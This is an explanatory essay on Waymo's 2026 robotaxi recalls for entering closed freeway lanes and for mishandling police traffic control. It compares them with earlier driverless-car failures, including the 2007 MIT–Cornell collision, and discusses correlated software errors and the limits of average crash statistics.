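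On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Shepardson, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that its cars may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it "in unusual circumstances". Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from these events and was still working on a remedy. It is keeping the cars off freeways until it has one. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* also reports no collisions or injuries from the 13 entries in spring.

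Press reports give two figures for the number of recalled cars, and both are correct because they refer to different recalls. The June recall covers 3,871 vehicles, all with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system and able to drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. CarScoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that the November recall for closed lanes, number 26E-086, covers 4,488 vehicles with the fifth- or sixth-generation system. Both figures count vehicles that run the software, whether or not they entered a closed lane.

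Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that, according to the DMV, three cars entered a closure on Route 101 on 5 November, before the update, whereas the recall report puts a group of three on 9 November, after it. These may be two separate events, with the first among the eight entries up to 6 November, or one of the dates may be wrong. The claim that cars kept entering closed lanes after the update therefore depends on the recall report, which was filed by Waymo, a company with no reason to make the update look worse.

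### A hazard ranked too high, or a closure missed

The June report is unusual because part of it seems to describe the planner. Waymo attributes the entries on 18 May to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" and/or not recognising that the lanes were under construction. The first is a planning fault, in which the system ranks two dangers in the wrong order, and the second is a perception fault. Because Waymo wrote "and/or", it is unclear how many of the seven cars had each fault, and the form's separate field for the cause is blank.

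The two faults can combine. Suppose a planner assigns a penalty of 100 to entering a closed lane and 120 to staying close to another hazard, such as debris. The car enters the closed lane because that penalty is lower. Raising it to 200 should keep the car out. But if the perception system assigns only a 40% probability to the lane being closed, and the planner multiplies the penalty by that probability, the result is 80 and the car still enters. The higher penalty then works only if recognition also improves. These numbers are illustrative, since Waymo has not published its planner's penalties, but the June remedy did address both faults.

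The stated reason for the autumn entries is less specific. Wilkins quotes it as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, crediting the DMV but linking to the federal recall report. This wording covers both perception and planning, and no longer includes other hazards. The June update may have corrected the priorities while recognition remained unreliable, or Waymo may have described the same mixture of faults in fewer words.

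Waymo's cars drove into lanes that cones had closed, which is almost the reverse of Apollo's detour, when it treated an open lane as blocked because of two cones at its edges. In both cases, a cone's meaning depends on the others around it, since a single cone beside a lane may mean nothing but a row across the lane closes it. The US standard for road signs and markings, the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, advises that cones closing a lane on a 65 mph road stand no more than 65 feet (about 20 metres) apart. A car fits easily through such a gap, so a planner that checks only for collisions would treat the lane as open. Making a planner less cautious about cones in general could fix Apollo's error but make Waymo's worse.

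It is also unclear whether a learned or a hand-written part caused Waymo's failure. In the design the company described in 2025, a trajectory into a closed lane has to come from the learned model and pass a separate checking layer, so that layer either did not recognise the closure or allowed the car to enter anyway.

### Police officers and school buses

In other Waymo records, the car changed its decision, or should have, because of what someone nearby was doing. In the second recall of 19 November, a car followed an officer's directions at an intersection, then something temporarily blocked the officer from view, and the car was in a collision. Waymo finished updating the software to address this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

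An officer's instruction still applies when a lorry blocks the car's view of the officer. Waymo's brief account suggests, but does not establish, that the car returned to the ordinary traffic rules at that moment. If it did, its decision changed even though nothing relevant had changed. A planner that stored the instruction would avoid this, but it would also need to detect when the officer gave a new one. The learned planners that store earlier plans have the same difficulty.

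In another incident, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in such a "traffic break", patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on so that crews can clear debris or an accident ahead. CarScoops reports that the Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. Overtaking a slow vehicle is often the best choice, so the car may have planned a path that would have been sensible if the police vehicles had just been slow traffic.

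The case most like the closed lanes involves school buses. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus but drove on before its lights had gone off or its stop arm had folded back. The cars were right to stop, and the reason for stopping still applied when they drove on. In the same filing, Waymo mentions features that keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles, so one reasonable rule may have overridden another, much as two rules in Apollo combined to leave it stuck at a stop sign.

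Waymo filed that recall in December 2025, after it had updated the software. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering nearly 3,000 vehicles into whether the update had worked. Shepardson reports that most of the violations happened after the date Waymo gave for deploying the remedy. Waymo's cars also kept failing around closed lanes after a software fix.

### Two cars and the same towed pickup

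An earlier Waymo recall shows how failures can come in groups. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was towing a pickup that faced backwards and was angled across a centre turn lane and a traffic lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt.

Mauricio Peña, then Waymo's chief safety officer, wrote in *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) that the software had incorrectly predicted the pickup's motion because the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions. Waymo updated its fleet between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024, and in February filed a recall covering 444 vehicles.

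Waymo did not publish the calculation that went wrong, but simple geometry shows how such an error could lead to a crash. Most vehicles move roughly along their own length. Suppose that the pickup is at 20 degrees to the road and moving at 10 metres per second, and that the software expects it to continue in the direction of its length. After two seconds, the predicted position is

$$10 \times 2 \times \sin 20^\circ \approx 6.8 \text{ m}$$

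to one side of the pickup's real position. That is almost two lane widths. The planner could then choose a path through a space that it expects to be empty but that the pickup still occupies. Even a planner that always finds the lowest-cost path would make this mistake, since the error is in the forecast it receives.

The second collision shows that the first was not due to chance, because two cars with the same software met the same unusual object and made the same error. A planner whose choice depended heavily on random samples might have hit the pickup once and avoided it the next time. The second collision adds little evidence about how often such scenes occur, because both cars met the same one.

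Human drivers' mistakes are less closely linked than those of cars running the same software. Suppose each of seven drivers has a 1% chance of misreading a closure, independently of the others. The chance that all seven misread it is 0.01⁷, or one in 100 trillion. For seven cars with identical software in nearly identical conditions, the chance could be close to 1%, because a closure that confuses one car will probably confuse them all. Of the 24 entries in the two closed-lane recalls, 15 occurred on just three days: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. It isn't clear from the reports whether all the cars on a given day met the same closure, but shared software would produce this kind of grouping.

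Shared software also lets a company correct every car once it finds the right fix. Waymo took 23 days to deploy its fix for the towed pickup across its whole fleet, and no one can correct a common misjudgement in thousands of human drivers that quickly. However, the autumn entries show that an incomplete fix also reaches every car.

### The MIT and Cornell collision of 2007

Researchers can say much more about a failure when they have the logs. The best example happened in November 2007, on a closed course rather than a public road. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, was holding its Urban Challenge for driverless cars at a former air base in California. MIT's car Talos and Cornell's car Skynet collided at low speed, and both went on to finish the course.

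Members of the two teams combined their records in *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008). Skynet kept stopping on an open road because wrongly matched sensor readings had produced a phantom obstacle. Talos could not recognise slow-moving vehicles as vehicles, so it planned its path as if Skynet were a fixed object. Talos passed Skynet and began to move back in front of it as Skynet set off again.

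Talos planned as though Skynet would stay where it was, but Skynet moved off without allowing for Talos cutting in. In *Decictor*, Apollo similarly treated a slow vehicle as stationary, but this caused a needless detour rather than a collision.

Talos used an RRT planner, which builds its path from random samples. Its known weaknesses, kinked paths and a failure to converge to the best one, were not among the causes the teams identified. More samples would not have corrected the error, because the planner would still have treated Skynet as stationary when checking each one. Fletcher and colleagues did find a fault in the motion planning, which gave too much weight to staying in the lane and too little to keeping away from the other vehicle.

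That is close to what Waymo reported in June 2026, when it said that its cars had prioritized avoiding other hazards over staying out of construction zones. The two systems have almost nothing else in common. The two university teams could also trace each car's decisions moment by moment, whereas Waymo's public filing covers seven incidents in a single clause.

### Why the average can still be good

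Waymo's overall crash record is much better than its record with closed lanes would suggest. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, found in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* that the company's driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries per mile than human drivers, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo has more recently reported 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure CarScoops repeats.

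The company has an interest in these results, and it chose which human drivers to compare its cars with. Even so, a difference this large is unlikely to come only from that choice. The 2025 study compared driving only on surface streets, which is a more important limitation. Waymo did not open freeway rides to the public until November of that year, so the study contains no evidence about closed freeway lanes.

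An average can also hide a serious weakness within the roads it covers. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 involves a certain kind of scene, and that the cars crash there 100 times as often as people do. On all other miles, they crash 4% as often. Relative to human drivers, their overall crash rate is

$$0.9999 \times 0.04 + 0.0001 \times 100 \approx 0.05$$

Suppose a fleet has 95% fewer crashes than human drivers but is 100 times worse than them in one kind of scene. Human drivers also drive into construction zones, and nobody has published how often either they or Waymo's cars enter closed lanes.

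None of the 24 recorded entries led to a collision, so they do not affect the crash rate, but this is limited evidence that such entries are safe. If each entry carried the same independent risk of a collision, 24 entries without one would be compatible with a risk of up to about 12% per entry (at 95% confidence). The uncertainty is greater because the entries came in groups. The people most at risk are the construction workers in the closed lanes, whom the DMV mentioned when it explained the ban.

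Wilkins reports that Waymo told Gizmodo recalls are "standard steps" in its approach to safety and that its data confirm it is making roads safer. California's regulator could act on the problem with closed lanes without disputing Waymo's average safety record. It barred the cars from freeways but let them keep carrying passengers on other roads.
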